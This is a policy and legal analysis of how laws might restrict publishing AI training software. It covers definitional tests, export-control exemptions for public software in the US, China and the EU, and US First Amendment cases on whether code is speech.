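If a program trains a model 700 times as fast on 1,000 chips as on one, its efficiency is 70%. A rule might restrict any program that exceeds 50% on 1,000 chips. But efficiency also depends on the model, the chips and the network. A repair to the network software, like the Apertus team's fix for libfabric, could raise a training program above 50% without anyone changing the program.

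Megatron-LM would exceed almost any sensible limit of this type. PyTorch would too, because it has its own tools for dividing a model among chips. A compiler would have no score. Nanochat, which usually runs on eight chips, would be legal, and so would most teaching material. Some weather researchers would need permission for the code they use to train large forecasting models.

Developers could respond by publishing code that won't run on more than a set number of chips, but anyone could delete the line that sets the limit. The export version of Netscape's browser had a similar weakness because it already contained the code for strong encryption. Fortify, a free program by the Australian Farrell McKay, patched it to use 128-bit keys everywhere. A limit on scale would be harder to bypass if the chips enforced it, as MIRI proposes for the links inside data centres.

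### Named lists

A law can avoid definitions by naming the restricted programs. Publishers would know whether their software was restricted, and a package registry, a service from which programs automatically download the software they depend on, could apply the list by name. Officials could include Megatron-LM and leave out PyTorch and every compiler without writing a general rule that distinguishes them.

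A list of restricted programs can miss new products released under new names. The American assault weapons ban of 1994 named 19 firearms and their copies and also restricted others by their features. Intratec, which made one of the named guns, the TEC-9 pistol, removed a few banned features and sold it as the AB-10, which stood for "After Ban". Software is easier to alter than a pistol. Changing one character gives a file a new digital fingerprint, and the Swiss team's modified Megatron-LM is already a separate program with its own name. A list could cover derivatives, but a coding agent can write a replacement that does the same job and shares no text with the original. Courts would then have to compare what the programs do, which would turn the list into a capability test.

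MIRI's AI Technique Whitelist instead lists what is allowed. Such a list blocks every new technique until it is approved, including harmless ones. MIRI would apply it above 10^22 FLOP, where it would affect few people. If a publication law used the same approach, any student who wrote an unusual optimizer would need permission to post it.

### The user's intent

Some lawmakers and campaigners prefer tests based on who makes or uses a program, and why, to tests based on the program itself. Privacy International (2018), a campaign group that had pressed for limits on surveillance exports, recommended that American rules on intrusion software consider the developer's intent, the final user and the intended use. The 2021 American rule partly does this by barring exporters from using its licence exception if they know, or have reason to know, that someone will use the item to interfere with a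 computer system without the owner's authorisation.

An intent test would leave PyTorch, Megatron-LM and compilers legal for almost everyone. A company would break the law if it supplied any of them to a customer it knew was planning a forbidden training run. This test is the least disruptive for researchers and ordinary businesses, and it comes closest to Howard's argument for regulating the use of AI rather than its release.

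A test based on what the supplier knows about the customer works for sales, support contracts and hosted coding agents. It does very little about public downloads, because whoever uploads a library to GitHub usually has no idea who will copy it, and a hidden project would not identify itself. To give the test any effect there, a government would have to require identity checks before download, which would end anonymous publication for everyone.

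### Features that officials can check in advance

A rule on publication has to work before release, because nobody can recall a file once people have copied it. *The Problem with Defining an "AGI Ban" by Outcome*, an essay by a lawyer, makes a similar argument about bans on artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most tasks). If a law forbids whatever could lead to human extinction, nobody can prove a violation until it is too late. The essay recommends banning identifiable precursors, such as an AI's ability to replicate without human help, and points to nuclear rules that use quantities like 8 kilograms of plutonium.

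The essay also warns that companies follow the letter of a rule while defeating its purpose, as they do with tax. It argues that the harm is tolerable when companies avoid a tax rule 80% of the time, but would not be if they avoided a ban on dangerous AI as often. This objection applies to simple numerical limits as well as vague definitions. One reader replied by proposing a ban on models with more than 10^12 weights, training runs above 10^25 FLOP, and models likely to score over 86% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Openly downloadable models passed that score in 2024. The reader accepted that better methods might one day make the limits too loose.

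*What could a policy banning AGI look like?*, the post that prompted the essay, questions how serious the lack of a precise definition is, and courts apply fuzzy terms like "reasonable" every day. Another reader, who works in Tokyo, described how Japan's tax authority keeps its lines deliberately vague, publishes answers to companies' questions and punishes attempts to exploit the wording. The reader conceded that such discretion could lead to corruption and instability, but thought the authority's professionalism prevented both.

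Discretion of that kind could work for a few dozen AI companies with lawyers and regular contact with a regulator. MIRI's Research Controls division, which would interpret and revise the restricted categories, is close to this model. The model suits publication much less well because the people who publish training code include students and volunteers, and a student who faces prison for guessing wrong will probably not publish at all. Bratus complained, among other things, that the key terms of the 2015 draft meant little outside conversations between specialists.

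Officials can read or run a program to check its capability, its scale and whether it is on a list. The code partly shows whether it was specially designed. Judging purpose and intent requires evidence about people, which usually emerges in an investigation after publication. But checking programs before publication would not necessarily identify the most important ones, as the case of Muon shows.

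### How the tests compare

| Test | Software wrongly caught | Software missed | Ease of evasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | A great deal, including PyTorch, homework and perhaps Python | Little | Moderate: publish abroad, or leave out a part that others can restore |
| Special design | Inspection and teaching tools, if the wording is loose | General tools that people use for training | Moderate: build training features into a general library |
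| Primary purpose | Little | PyTorch and many new methods | Easy: change the description or add other uses |
| Scale or performance | Large scientific training programs | Small trainers and new optimizers | Easy if the limit sits in editable code |
| Named list | Very little | Anything new, renamed or rewritten | Very easy |
| User's intent | Very little | Nearly all anonymous downloads | Easy: conceal the plan |

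The tests that rarely catch the wrong software are mostly the easiest to evade. A capability test is the hardest to evade by rewriting a program, but it would bring PyTorch and university courses under the law, and developers could still avoid it by working in another country, as they did under the encryption controls. Special design is the most promising single test, although the 2013 version needed two rounds of renegotiation and several exemptions to become usable.

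Most laws in this field combine several tests. The current American rule on hacking tools, for example, combines a special-design test with exemptions and a condition on what the exporter knows. A similar rule on training software could cover programs specially designed to train one model across more than 1,000 chips, exclude compilers and numerical libraries by name, and exempt models for weather or medicine.

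Such a rule would cover Megatron-LM but not compilers. Officials would have to decide separately on PyTorch, since they might restrict only its modules for splitting a model. The rule would not cover nanoGPT, llm.c or software that links many small sites, which a hidden developer with few chips would want. Lawmakers could cover these programs by lowering the limit to eight chips, but the rule would then also apply to nanochat and to anyone who teaches students to train a model on several GPUs.

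## How export rules treat software that is already public

Most countries with export controls exempt software that anyone can download, and this exemption would apply whichever of these tests lawmakers chose. Megatron-LM is already public, so a rule with this exemption would not cover it even if it met the rule's definition.

### The published-software exemption

The Wassenaar Arrangement exempts software "in the public domain" through a general note to its control list. Software qualifies if people can get it without restrictions on passing it on, whereas in copyright law the phrase means that a work has no owner. Copyright does not count as a restriction under the note, so PyTorch qualifies even though its contributors own the copyright. It is less clear whether the Apertus weights qualify, because users must accept a usage policy to get them.

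Governments exempt public software for practical reasons. A foreign army can copy a public file as easily as a student can, so a licence requirement would burden honest exporters and stop almost nobody. Science also depends on open exchange. A 1985 directive from President Reagan set the American policy that basic research should stay unrestricted, and that officials should classify any result they need to keep secret. The constitutional protection of speech also limits how far American officials can restrict publication.

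Oddly, this can make public sharing easier than private sharing. An engineer may need a licence to email a controlled program to one colleague abroad, but not to post it publicly online.

It is unclear whether the exemption for public software covers a first release, because the software is still private at the moment of uploading. The upload also makes it available in other countries, which looks a lot like exporting it. Two American departments have treated first releases differently. Under the Commerce Department's regulations, posting software on a public website counts as publishing it, so the upload normally needs no licence. The State Department, which controls military technology, told the Texas group Defense Distributed in 2013 to take down its plans for a 3D-printed pistol until officials had ruled on them. In 2015 it proposed that technical data should count as public only if the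 person who released it had authority to do so, but it left that clause out when it revised its definitions the following year.

The Commerce Department lets developers remove almost any program from export controls by publishing it. The State Department's proposal would have officials decide what may become public, and its exemption for public software would protect only people who copy a program after its release.

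### What China's draft would control

The closest existing rule to a limit on training software is a draft that China's commerce and science ministries published on 16 October 2026. It would add 40 technologies, 23 in AI and the rest in medicine and solar power, to a catalogue of technologies that China bans from export or allows out only under licence. The ministries have revised the catalogue several times since 2001. In 2020 they added algorithms, after the first Trump administration threatened to ban TikTok unless it sold its American business (The Straits Times, *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech*, 2026).

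The draft would prohibit the export of 6 of the AI technologies and restrict the export of 17, according to *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), an analysis by the Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal. *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), by the American firm Akin, describes the technologies in English. The prohibited group includes AI that writes malicious code able to attack critical infrastructure, and models that companies train on what Chinese law calls "core data" and offer as a service. The restricted group includes chip designs, tools for finding software flaws, and translation between Chinese and minority languages.

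The restricted entry that matters most for training software covers the "core technology" of large models. It applies if a model meets any one of three conditions:

- its training took at least 10^26 FLOP
- it has at least 2 trillion weights
- it ranks in the global top 10 for certain abilities at the time of export

Core technology includes the model's weights and important saved versions of them, the source code, the architecture, and methods for optimising training and running the model faster. A company that sent a foreign partner only its training code would therefore need a licence, as Jincheng Tongda & Neal warn their clients.

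The three conditions would affect Chinese developers very differently. ChinaTalk (2026), a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, reported that no released Chinese model had reached 10^26 FLOP by 20 October. The largest had used about a fifth of that. Four had passed 2 trillion weights, including Moonshot's Kimi K3. Many Chinese models are mixtures of experts, so they can have very many weights without needing as much computation to train. A limit on weights would cover these models, but developers could build new ones just below it.

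The ranking condition is the vaguest. According to ChinaTalk, a model can meet it on overall performance, specialised abilities, worldwide usage, safety or training efficiency, and the draft doesn't specify whose ranking counts. Training efficiency is an unexpected measure for a rule on powerful models, since a fairly small model that was unusually cheap to train might rank in the top 10 on that alone, and its training code would then need a licence. Whether the code is restricted could also change between the day its author finished it and the day someone sent it abroad, because other companies had released new models in the meantime.

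Another group of entries covers software and methods for clusters of more than 10,000 AI processors, if they also meet performance thresholds. These include methods for linking chips, handling failures, scheduling communication, and combining chips of different types. Engineers need all of these for very large training runs, such as Meta's Llama 3 run on about 16,000 GPUs. The Apertus run, with up to 4,096 GPUs, would have been well below the limit.

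The two law firms describe no entries for compilers, programming languages or general numerical libraries, and the ministry says that the vast majority of AI technology would remain free to export. The draft does cover AI agents that plan tasks, use tools and work together, above certain thresholds, so a capable coding agent might need a licence. The ministry says it is worried about misuse and loss of control of such technology, and its explanation does not mention agents' ability to write training software. The draft is therefore not an example of a limit on software spreading to the tools used to make it.

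### Publishing under China's draft

The ministry addressed published work in a set of questions and answers, reproduced in full by the Chinese technology site ITHome (2026). Technology already in the public domain through open-source release, academic papers or similar means would be outside the controls. Technology that a developer wants to make open source would qualify for an automatic licence, and the ministry expects such exports to go ahead essentially as soon as the developer reports them. *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*, the English version in the state-owned newspaper Global Times, says they could "proceed upon registration".

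China treats a first release as an export, but officials approve it almost automatically. The ministry's general test is whether restricted technology moves from China to another country.

| How a restricted model reaches foreign users | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Online access through a website, app or programming interface | Outside the model controls |
| A lightweight version on the user's own device | Outside the model controls |
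| A copy on the Chinese company's own cloud abroad | Export, with an automatic licence available |
| Weights that a foreign customer receives and runs | Export that needs a licence |
| First open-source release | Export, with an automatic licence available |
| Copies of a release that is already public | Outside the controls |

Automatic licences are available only for restricted technologies, according to Akin, while the exclusion for public material covers all 23 AI entries. Someone who published a prohibited program would break the law, but the program would then be public. Officials would have to decide whether a program released unlawfully counts as public, which is the problem that the State Department's 2015 clause addressed.

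The ministries chose to exempt public material for AI, but not for every industry. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer notes in *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) that the solar entries have neither this exemption nor easier licences. Chinese AI companies gain foreign users by publishing their models, so a strict rule would have harmed them much more.

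One part of the announcement took effect at once, on 16 October. Until the revised catalogue takes effect, anyone exporting a listed technology must first register with the commerce ministry. This applies to sales of technology, licences to foreign users, and transfers of control to a foreign owner, including exports already under way. Exporters must judge for themselves whether their technology is on the list. Registration is not a licence, and Jincheng Tongda & Neal caution against treating the proposed bans as law. The registration form has a question about exports without a contract, which ChinaTalk takes as a possible reference to open-sourcing, because people can download files without signing a contract.

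DeepSeek and another Chinese developer, MiniMax, completed the new procedure within a week. ITHome and *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026) reported that on 22 October a social-media account of China's state broadcaster said both had registered and completed their open-source releases and overseas licensing. The speed suggests that registration need not delay a release, but both companies are prominent, and the government had an interest in showing that the system worked. A student with an unusual optimizer might find it harder to know whether to register.

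Comments closed on 15 November, and reports up to early December mention no final catalogue. The previous revision took a little over six months. The ministries consulted on it in January 2025 and published the final version on 15 July, according to Geopolitechs' *MOFCOM Tightens Export Controls on Gallium Extraction and Battery Cathode Material Technologies* (2025). At the same pace, the AI entries would become final in late April 2027.

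Chinese AI companies may already be responding in part to the proposed export ban. *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* (Ding and Anderson, mid-November) reported that Alibaba had launched its newest flagship model without the weights, and that Tencent and Moonshot had reduced their models' hacking abilities before release. But Alibaba also had commercial reasons to keep its best model closed. Tencent and Moonshot may also have been reacting to hackers, who were already using Chinese open-weight models in attacks.

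According to ChinaTalk, the draft also gives developers an incentive to release large models early, because anything they publish before the final rule takes effect would already be public and therefore exempt. A safety limit with the same exemption and a long consultation would create the same incentive for training software.

The draft's aims differ from those of a limit on dangerous AI. ChinaTalk sorts its entries into those that protect intellectual property and those that protect state security. The ministry does mention keeping AI under human control, and *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*, a report by Xie and Huang (2026) for the state news agency Xinhua, quotes the ministry's spokesperson on cooperating with other countries against the risks of AI spreading and of losing control of it. But nothing in the draft would slow the research, and Chinese companies could go on developing and sharing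 all the restricted technology inside China.

### American rules on software and models

No American export rule covers AI training software in general. The main export rules are the Export Administration Regulations, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers. Published software is not "subject to" these regulations, so BIS normally cannot control where it goes. The exemption covers downloads from public websites, as well as manuscripts that researchers send to foreign co-authors or reviewers with the intention of publishing them.

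The closest thing to a control on training software was very narrow. In January 2020 BIS began requiring a licence to export certain image-analysis software to any country except Canada. The rule covered software that let a user mark objects in satellite or similar imagery through a graphical interface, then train a neural network to find more of them. BIS placed it in a temporary category that lapses unless renewed. Published software stayed exempt, so the control did not affect the public libraries that a competent team could use to build something similar.

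The ordinary rules apply to unpublished training software, and American companies can send most of it to most countries without a licence. The main obstacle is the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American goods, software or technology. BIS added Zhipu, the Chinese developer of the GLM models, in January 2025. An American engineer would need a licence to email Zhipu a private training script, but Zhipu's engineers could download Megatron-LM from its public page.

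BIS has made exceptions to the exemption for published software. After 2000, publishers of encryption source code still had to notify the government, a duty that BIS limited in 2021 to code that uses unusual methods. In 2020 it made a stricter exception for computer files that a 3D printer or machine tool can turn directly into a gun. These files remain under export rules even after someone posts them online. Lawmakers could use either exception as a model for training software, by requiring a notice that takes the publisher a few minutes or a licence that is still needed after release.

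For a few months in 2025, American regulations contained a control on AI models. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS issued that January, would have required licences to export the weights of models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. It did not cover training code, and it exempted open-weight models. It also exempted any closed model weaker than the best open-weight one, so the rule would have covered fewer closed models each time someone published a better open-weight model.

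In May 2025, two days before most companies had to comply, BIS announced that it would withdraw the rule and not enforce it. ChinaTalk dates the rescission from that announcement. BIS formally repealed the rule with a new chip rule released on 16 November 2026, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). China's draft uses the same 10^26 figure but covers source code and training methods as well as weights.

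The Commerce Department can also require a single company to get a licence for a particular item by sending it a letter, without first publishing a rule or asking for comments. In June 2026 the department sent letters to Anthropic about its models. *贸易相关措施与法律服务周报* (2026), a weekly trade bulletin from 深圳市商务发展促进中心, a Shenzhen city government agency, listed on 22 June an American ban on foreign parties using two AI models. By 6 July it had listed the department's withdrawal of its export-control order on Anthropic's core models.

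The short-lived order covered foreigners' use of a model, which China's draft expressly leaves alone. It also shows how quickly officials can act without writing a general definition. A letter could in principle cover a company's unpublished training software. It is less clear that a letter could stop the company from publishing that software, because posting it would normally take it outside the regulations the letter relies on.

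American policy otherwise concentrates on computing power. The November rule requires a licence for chips going to any data centre in the world that will give companies based in China and certain other countries remote use of more computing power than about 750 Nvidia H100 processors provide. At the speed MIRI assumes, that many processors would reach 10^24 FLOP in a little over two weeks. Operators that already provide such services must get permission by 17 February 2027 to continue, according to guidance described in VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026).

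Early reports suggest that access to chips matters more to these companies than access to American software. One source cited by VOA thought the rule could delay Zhipu's next flagship model into 2027. Another expected the gap between Moonshot's major releases to grow from about six months to more than a year if the company lost all overseas computing. Both companies can still download any public American training library. A 2025 bill by Senator Josh Hawley would have cut off much more of the exchange with China, but Congress has not passed it.

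### Open-source tools in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act regulates AI systems and models. Article 25 requires a company that makes a high-risk system, such as software that screens job applicants, to have a written agreement with its suppliers of tools and components, so that it gets the information and technical help it needs to comply. This requirement does not apply to suppliers that offer their tools to the public under a free and open-source licence.

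PyTorch's developers therefore don't have to provide paperwork to a company that uses PyTorch to build a recruitment system. Under the Act's preamble, putting a component in an open repository does not in itself make it a commercial product, but charging for it or for support can. The preamble encourages developers to document their tools but doesn't require them to.

The exemption does not extend to general-purpose AI models. Developers of open models have lighter documentation duties than other developers, unless their model poses systemic risk. A company that published a model above the Act's 10^25 FLOP threshold would normally have to assess and reduce the model's risks, but Nvidia would have no duties under Article 25 for publishing the library used to train it.

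This is evidence that a law can regulate powerful models without covering the software behind them. But European lawmakers had an easier task than MIRI, because they wanted developers to handle risks responsibly and were not trying to stop training methods from spreading. The EU's separate export regulation also has the same public-domain exemption as the Wassenaar list.

### A safety limit with the exemption and without it

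If a government restricted the export of new large-scale training software but exempted published software, as the United States does, companies would need permission to sell or privately pass such software to foreign customers. They could still post it online, as could any employee whose employer agreed. The restriction would mostly protect methods that companies already keep secret, and the public releases that worry MIRI would continue.

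China's version would give officials more, because they would learn of a release before it happened and could later replace the automatic licence with a real decision if they thought publication had become too dangerous. Developers would already know where to apply, and officials would have a record of who publishes what. Critics of publication limits can object that a mild reporting duty could become a ban without much debate. Notice would also be of little use for a method like Muon, whose importance became clear only later.

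Removing the exemption altogether would bring every existing copy of Megatron-LM under control, including those on university servers and employees' laptops. Officials could not recall these copies, and people who had downloaded them lawfully might commit an offence by sending one abroad. Removing the exemption would also delay updates. PyTorch's developers accept dozens of changes on an ordinary working day, and each change makes new code public. If a licence took a month, the official version would always be a month behind, including its security fixes.

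A cut-off date would avoid much of this. Software that was already public when the rule took effect would stay unrestricted, and only later releases in a narrow class would need approval. Leaving older software unrestricted would do little harm, because only new methods would further weaken a limit on computation.

Drafters would then have to say when a modified program counts as a new one. Updating old copies of Megatron-LM to run on new chips adds no new training method, so a rule could exempt repairs and compatibility work. Developers and officials would sometimes disagree about what counts as a repair, because fixing slow communication between chips can speed up training as much as a new algorithm.

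Another problem is that export rules don't restrict sharing within the country. An American developer could pass a controlled program to thousands of other Americans, any of whom might use it to build a dangerous system or leak it abroad. A safety limit would also have to cover domestic publication.

For a limit like MIRI's to hold, the United States and China would also both have to narrow their exemptions for published software, covering the same class of software at about the same time. If only one did, its developers would lose the right to publish while keeping access to everything the other country released.

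## Whether publishing training code is protected speech

A limit on publishing training code within the United States would face a challenge under the First Amendment, which bars the government from "abridging the freedom of speech". Federal appeals courts have disagreed about when publishing code counts as speech, and the Supreme Court has never ruled on the question.

### The argument and the reply

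People read source code as well as run it. A researcher who wants to show colleagues exactly how a new optimizer works will often send the code, because a description in English leaves out details. If code carries ideas in this way, publishing it is speech, and requiring the researcher to get a licence first is a prior restraint, meaning a restriction imposed before the speech occurs.

American courts distrust prior restraints, which block speech before it is published, even more than punishment afterwards, because the public never sees what the censor removed. In the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, the Supreme Court let newspapers publish a secret history of the Vietnam War. Justice Potter Stewart wrote that the government could block publication only if it would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country, a test few publications would meet.

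The counterargument is that code does more than express ideas, because a program can make a computer act without anyone understanding it, while a recipe needs a cook to follow it. If a law restricts code because of what the code does, courts usually apply intermediate scrutiny, under which the government must show that the law serves an important interest and doesn't restrict much more speech than necessary. If a law singles out a subject or an opinion, courts apply strict scrutiny, which requires a compelling interest and a much closer fit. Governments often win under intermediate scrutiny but seldom under strict scrutiny.

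### The encryption cases

Daniel Bernstein wrote an encryption program called Snuffle as a doctoral student at Berkeley. Its source code filled fewer than four printed pages, about the length of microgpt. Export rules covered encryption but not one-way hash functions, which turn data into a short code that nobody can reverse. Bernstein thought this distinction absurd, and Snuffle showed how to make any good hash function into an encryption system. He left the hash function out, so the program could not encrypt anything until a user added one.

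The State Department told Bernstein that he needed a licence to publish the code, a paper explaining it and instructions in English. It withdrew the claim about the paper in 1995, after he sued. In May 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeal court for the western states, ruled for him two to one.

Fletcher (1999), writing for the majority in *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*, reasoned that cryptographers use source code to express ideas much as mathematicians use equations. The majority held the licensing rules unconstitutional because officials had almost unlimited discretion and could delay a decision indefinitely by referring it to the president, and because applicants could not challenge a refusal in court. Fletcher called the ruling narrow and wrote that much software expresses nothing. The majority gave no opinion on object code, the machine-readable form that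 a compiler produces from source code.

Judge Nelson, in dissent, called encryption source code "a building tool". Most people who obtain it want to keep messages secret and have no interest in discussing how it works. The rules let anyone export a printed book containing the code, which Nelson took as evidence that the government was not trying to suppress ideas.

Fletcher's opinion binds no court, although people often cite the case as having settled that code is speech. In *Bernstein v. U.S. Dept. of Justice*, Hug (1999) withdrew the opinion on 30 September 1999, less than five months after it was issued, and announced that a larger group of the court's judges would rehear the case. The government relaxed its encryption rules a few months later, and the rehearing never happened.

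The encryption ruling that still stands came in the case of Peter Junger, who taught computer law at Case Western Reserve University in Ohio and wanted to post his own encryption programs on his website. According to the ACLU of Ohio's *Junger v. Daley*, he also worried that the rules might prevent him from admitting foreign students to his class. In April 2000 the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. It compared code to a musical score, which musicians can read but most people can't.

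The court did not strike down the export rule, which the government had already changed by then. It told the trial court to apply intermediate scrutiny and to consider what the code could do.

### DVDs and printed guns

*Universal v. Corley* shows that a publisher may gain little by establishing that code is speech. In 2001 the Second Circuit upheld an order that barred Eric Corley, who published a hacker magazine, from posting the DVD-unlocking program DeCSS or knowingly linking to sites that carried it. The court accepted that programmers communicate with one another through code, and presumed that this covers object code as well as source code. But it held that a programmer's instructions to a computer are never speech. The law applied to DeCSS only because the program could unlock discs, so the court used intermediate scrutiny and found that the order met that standard.

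In February 2026 the Third Circuit made it harder for publishers to show that their code is speech. New Jersey had made it a crime to give unlicensed people in the state digital instructions that could program a 3D printer to make a gun. Defense Distributed, the Texas group whose pistol files the State Department had ordered offline in 2013, challenged the law. Krause (2026) wrote for the court in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* that code can be speech but judges can't assume it is. The publisher has to show that the particular use of the code expresses something.

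Judges must consider whether the code is source or object code, how people use it, who is communicating with whom, what the code is for, and what it communicates, if anything. Krause rejected the comparison with a musical score because a score has no purely functional use. A closer comparison was an aeronautical chart, which courts have treated as a product even though it conveys information. Krause added that laws against distributing ransomware do not violate the First Amendment merely because ransomware is code.

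The court never decided whether the gun files were speech, because Defense Distributed had listed file types without explaining what the files contained or how people used them, and had turned down a chance to add those facts. The New York Law Journal's *In Groundbreaking Decision Third Circuit Finds No Constitutional Barrier to Regulating Distribution* (2026), which the gun-control group Everytown also carries, therefore has a title that somewhat overstates the ruling. Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026) is more balanced. It reports that technology companies' chances of protection improved but now depend on how expressive judges find their code.

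In August Defense Distributed (2026) asked the Supreme Court to decide whether the First Amendment covers communicative code automatically or only with further evidence of expression, and argued that the appeal courts now disagree. New Jersey at first chose not to file a response. The docket for *Defense Distributed v. Davenport* (2026) shows that the Court then asked for one, which usually means that at least one justice wanted a closer look. The state filed it on 25 November, and the Court has not announced whether it will take the case. The Court refused to hear the group's earlier dispute with the State Department, according to Certpool's *Defense Distributed v. Department of State*.

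### The hydrogen bomb article

Twenty years before the Bernstein case, the government argued that publishing an article on the hydrogen bomb would cause immediate disaster, and a judge accepted that argument. The government did not make the same argument about publishing Snuffle in Bernstein.

Weapon designs are "born secret" under the Atomic Energy Act, the 1946 law on nuclear secrecy. In 1979 Judge Robert Warren blocked *The Progressive*, a Wisconsin magazine, from publishing an article by Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. Warren accepted that the article was probably not a do-it-yourself guide, but thought it might help a medium-sized country build a bomb sooner.

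About six months later, another Wisconsin newspaper published a letter containing much of the same information. The government dropped its case, so no higher court ruled on the order or the born-secret rule, which remains law.

Warren's reasoning is the nearest American precedent for restricting training software, because he blocked an article on the grounds that it might help someone build a weapon sooner. But a trial judge's ruling doesn't bind other courts, and nobody doubted what that weapon could do.

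In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) consider a similar system for AI research, in which officials could classify dangerous methods. Their doubts about its legality carry some weight because they think the policy is sound and Scher works for MIRI. They expect courts to treat classification as a prior restraint and to demand hard evidence of danger. They wrote that AI had not yet shown destructive power comparable to a bomb's, and they found no clear precedent for restraining publication because of a speculative risk, even a risk of extinction.

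MIRI's own argument makes the test harder to meet. MIRI worries about the combined effect of many improvements over years, most of which are harmless on their own, but a court considers one publication at a time. It would have to find that a particular optimizer or training script would surely cause direct and immediate damage, even though a disaster would also require a large supply of chips, a training run and a model that nobody could control. Warren blocked the hydrogen bomb article even though it also needed factories and years of work to become dangerous, so a judge convinced of the danger might do the same for AI.

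### A paper, a script, a compiled library and model weights

None of these courts was dealing with AI, so the table applies their reasoning by analogy.

| Item | Ninth Circuit, 1999 (withdrawn) | Sixth Circuit, 2000 | Second Circuit, 2001 | Third Circuit, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paper describing a method | Speech | Speech | Speech | Speech |
| Training script | Speech if researchers use code to exchange ideas | Speech | Speech between programmers, but a law can target what it does | Speech if the publisher shows an expressive use |
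| Compiled library | Left open | Not decided | Presumed speech between programmers | Probably not speech |
| Model weights | Doubtful | Not decided | Speech only if people can learn from them directly | Probably not speech |

**A paper** has the strongest claim to protection as speech, and even the State Department gave up trying to require a license for Bernstein's. MIRI's draft would forbid publishing Banned research in any form, and its ban on papers would be the hardest part to defend in an American court. A law that exempted papers would be easier to defend but much weaker, now that coding agents can turn a description into a working program.

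**A training script** also has a good claim to protection as speech. Karpathy wrote microgpt for people to read, and entrants in the NanoGPT speedrun learn from one another's code. Bernstein won partly because cryptographers testified that they exchange ideas in source code and the government offered no evidence to the contrary. AI researchers could easily give similar testimony.

Fletcher's argument that a computer can't use source code until someone compiles it fits training scripts less well. Most training scripts are in Python, which the computer translates as the program runs, so the file a student reads is the same file that trains the model. This gives the government a slightly better argument that the script is a tool.

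The outcome would probably depend on why the law restricted the script. A limit on programs that can split a model across 1,000 chips would target what the software does, as the copyright law did in *Corley*, while a limit on new methods because other researchers might learn them would target ideas. Fletcher warned that blocking the flow of scientific ideas, as distinct from products, would "strike deep into the heartland of the First Amendment". MIRI wants to limit publication mainly because methods spread, so the more closely a law followed MIRI's reasoning, the harder it would be to defend in court.

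A compiled library, such as the ready-to-run files most people download when they install PyTorch, is much harder to defend as speech. Almost nobody reads such files, and the Third Circuit's test would require the publisher to show that somebody does. Officials could probably restrict them with little legal risk, but this would achieve very little while the source code remained public, because anyone could compile it.

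**Model weights** probably have the weakest claim of the four. The largest Apertus model consists of 70 billion numbers, and people don't use such lists to explain ideas to each other. Mark and Scher conclude that the First Amendment probably protects training algorithms, which people write, discuss and teach, but not weights, which instruct a machine. They overstate the Ninth Circuit's ruling when they write that it declined to protect object code, since Fletcher left the question open. The later Third Circuit ruling supports them better.

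There is still a case for treating weights as speech, because scientists study them to learn how models work and publishing them lets others check a developer's results. A university that released a model for these reasons would have a better claim than a company that released one for customers to run. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, regards the status of weights as unclear.

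A bolder argument is that a language model's output is speech, so the government has no more right to regulate AI than to regulate the *New York Times*. *LLMs and SCOTUS*, an essay from March 2026, makes this argument but expects the Supreme Court to side with the government. A reader objected that most AI regulation targets conduct such as safety testing, and that conduct doesn't become speech just because it leads to text. Even if a chatbot's output were speech, protecting the code that trained it would require a separate argument.

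The law therefore gives governments more room to limit weights than to limit research. That would suit someone who mainly fears the misuse of finished models, but it is a problem for MIRI, which wants to stop better methods from reaching hidden developers.

### Licences that might survive

A government that wanted a licence for training code could learn from the failure of the encryption licences. Fletcher measured them against *Freedman v. Maryland*, a 1965 case about film censorship, in which the Supreme Court set three conditions:

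- the censor must decide within a short, fixed time
- the applicant must be able to get a quick ruling from a judge
- the censor must go to court to suppress the work, and must prove its case

Judges disagree about whether the last condition applies to every licence. Vagle advises building First Amendment protections into any licensing system for weights, whether or not weights turn out to be speech. This advice applies more strongly to training code, which is more likely to be speech.

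A licence needs such protections even if the government cares only about what the code does. All three judges in Bernstein's case, including Nelson, agreed that the government's purpose doesn't matter in deciding whether a licence is a prior restraint. Lawmakers might therefore do better to penalise distributing a narrow class of software, as in *Corley* and New Jersey, than to require official approval in advance. But a penalty would usually come after other people had copied the file.

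MIRI's system would have difficulty meeting the conditions in *Freedman*, because an international body would decide which research to restrict, while an American court would want clear criteria and the power to review a refusal. The 30-day limit on the director's emergency changes might help, but only if a judge could hear an appeal within that time.

Clear wording would matter too. Defense Distributed argued that the phrase "may be used" made the New Jersey law too vague, but the Third Circuit disagreed because the law covered only a narrow category of digital files. MIRI's draft doesn't define the "controlled tools" it would ban people from providing, so the ban would be more vulnerable to the same argument.

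Mark and Scher are more hopeful about licences for releasing models. They rely partly on *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project*, in which the Supreme Court in 2010 upheld a ban on teaching law and peacemaking to designated terrorist groups, without requiring proof that an attack was near. They infer that courts may accept a future danger as a compelling reason for a restriction. But that ban covered help given directly to named organisations, and the Court stressed that people remained free to speak independently. The decision would support a rule against coaching a named company more readily than a rule against posting a file publicly.

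The safest option would be a duty to notify officials, like the one that replaced most encryption licences in 2000, because no official could refuse permission to publish.

### Outside the United States

Chinese developers could not bring a case like Bernstein's. China's constitution mentions freedom of speech, but Chinese courts cannot strike down a law for violating it. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* notes that the companies behind popular Chinese open-weight models must follow Beijing's laws and content rules. If the commerce ministry began refusing the automatic licences it has proposed for open-source releases, DeepSeek could appeal to officials, but it could not rely on a constitutional right to publish.

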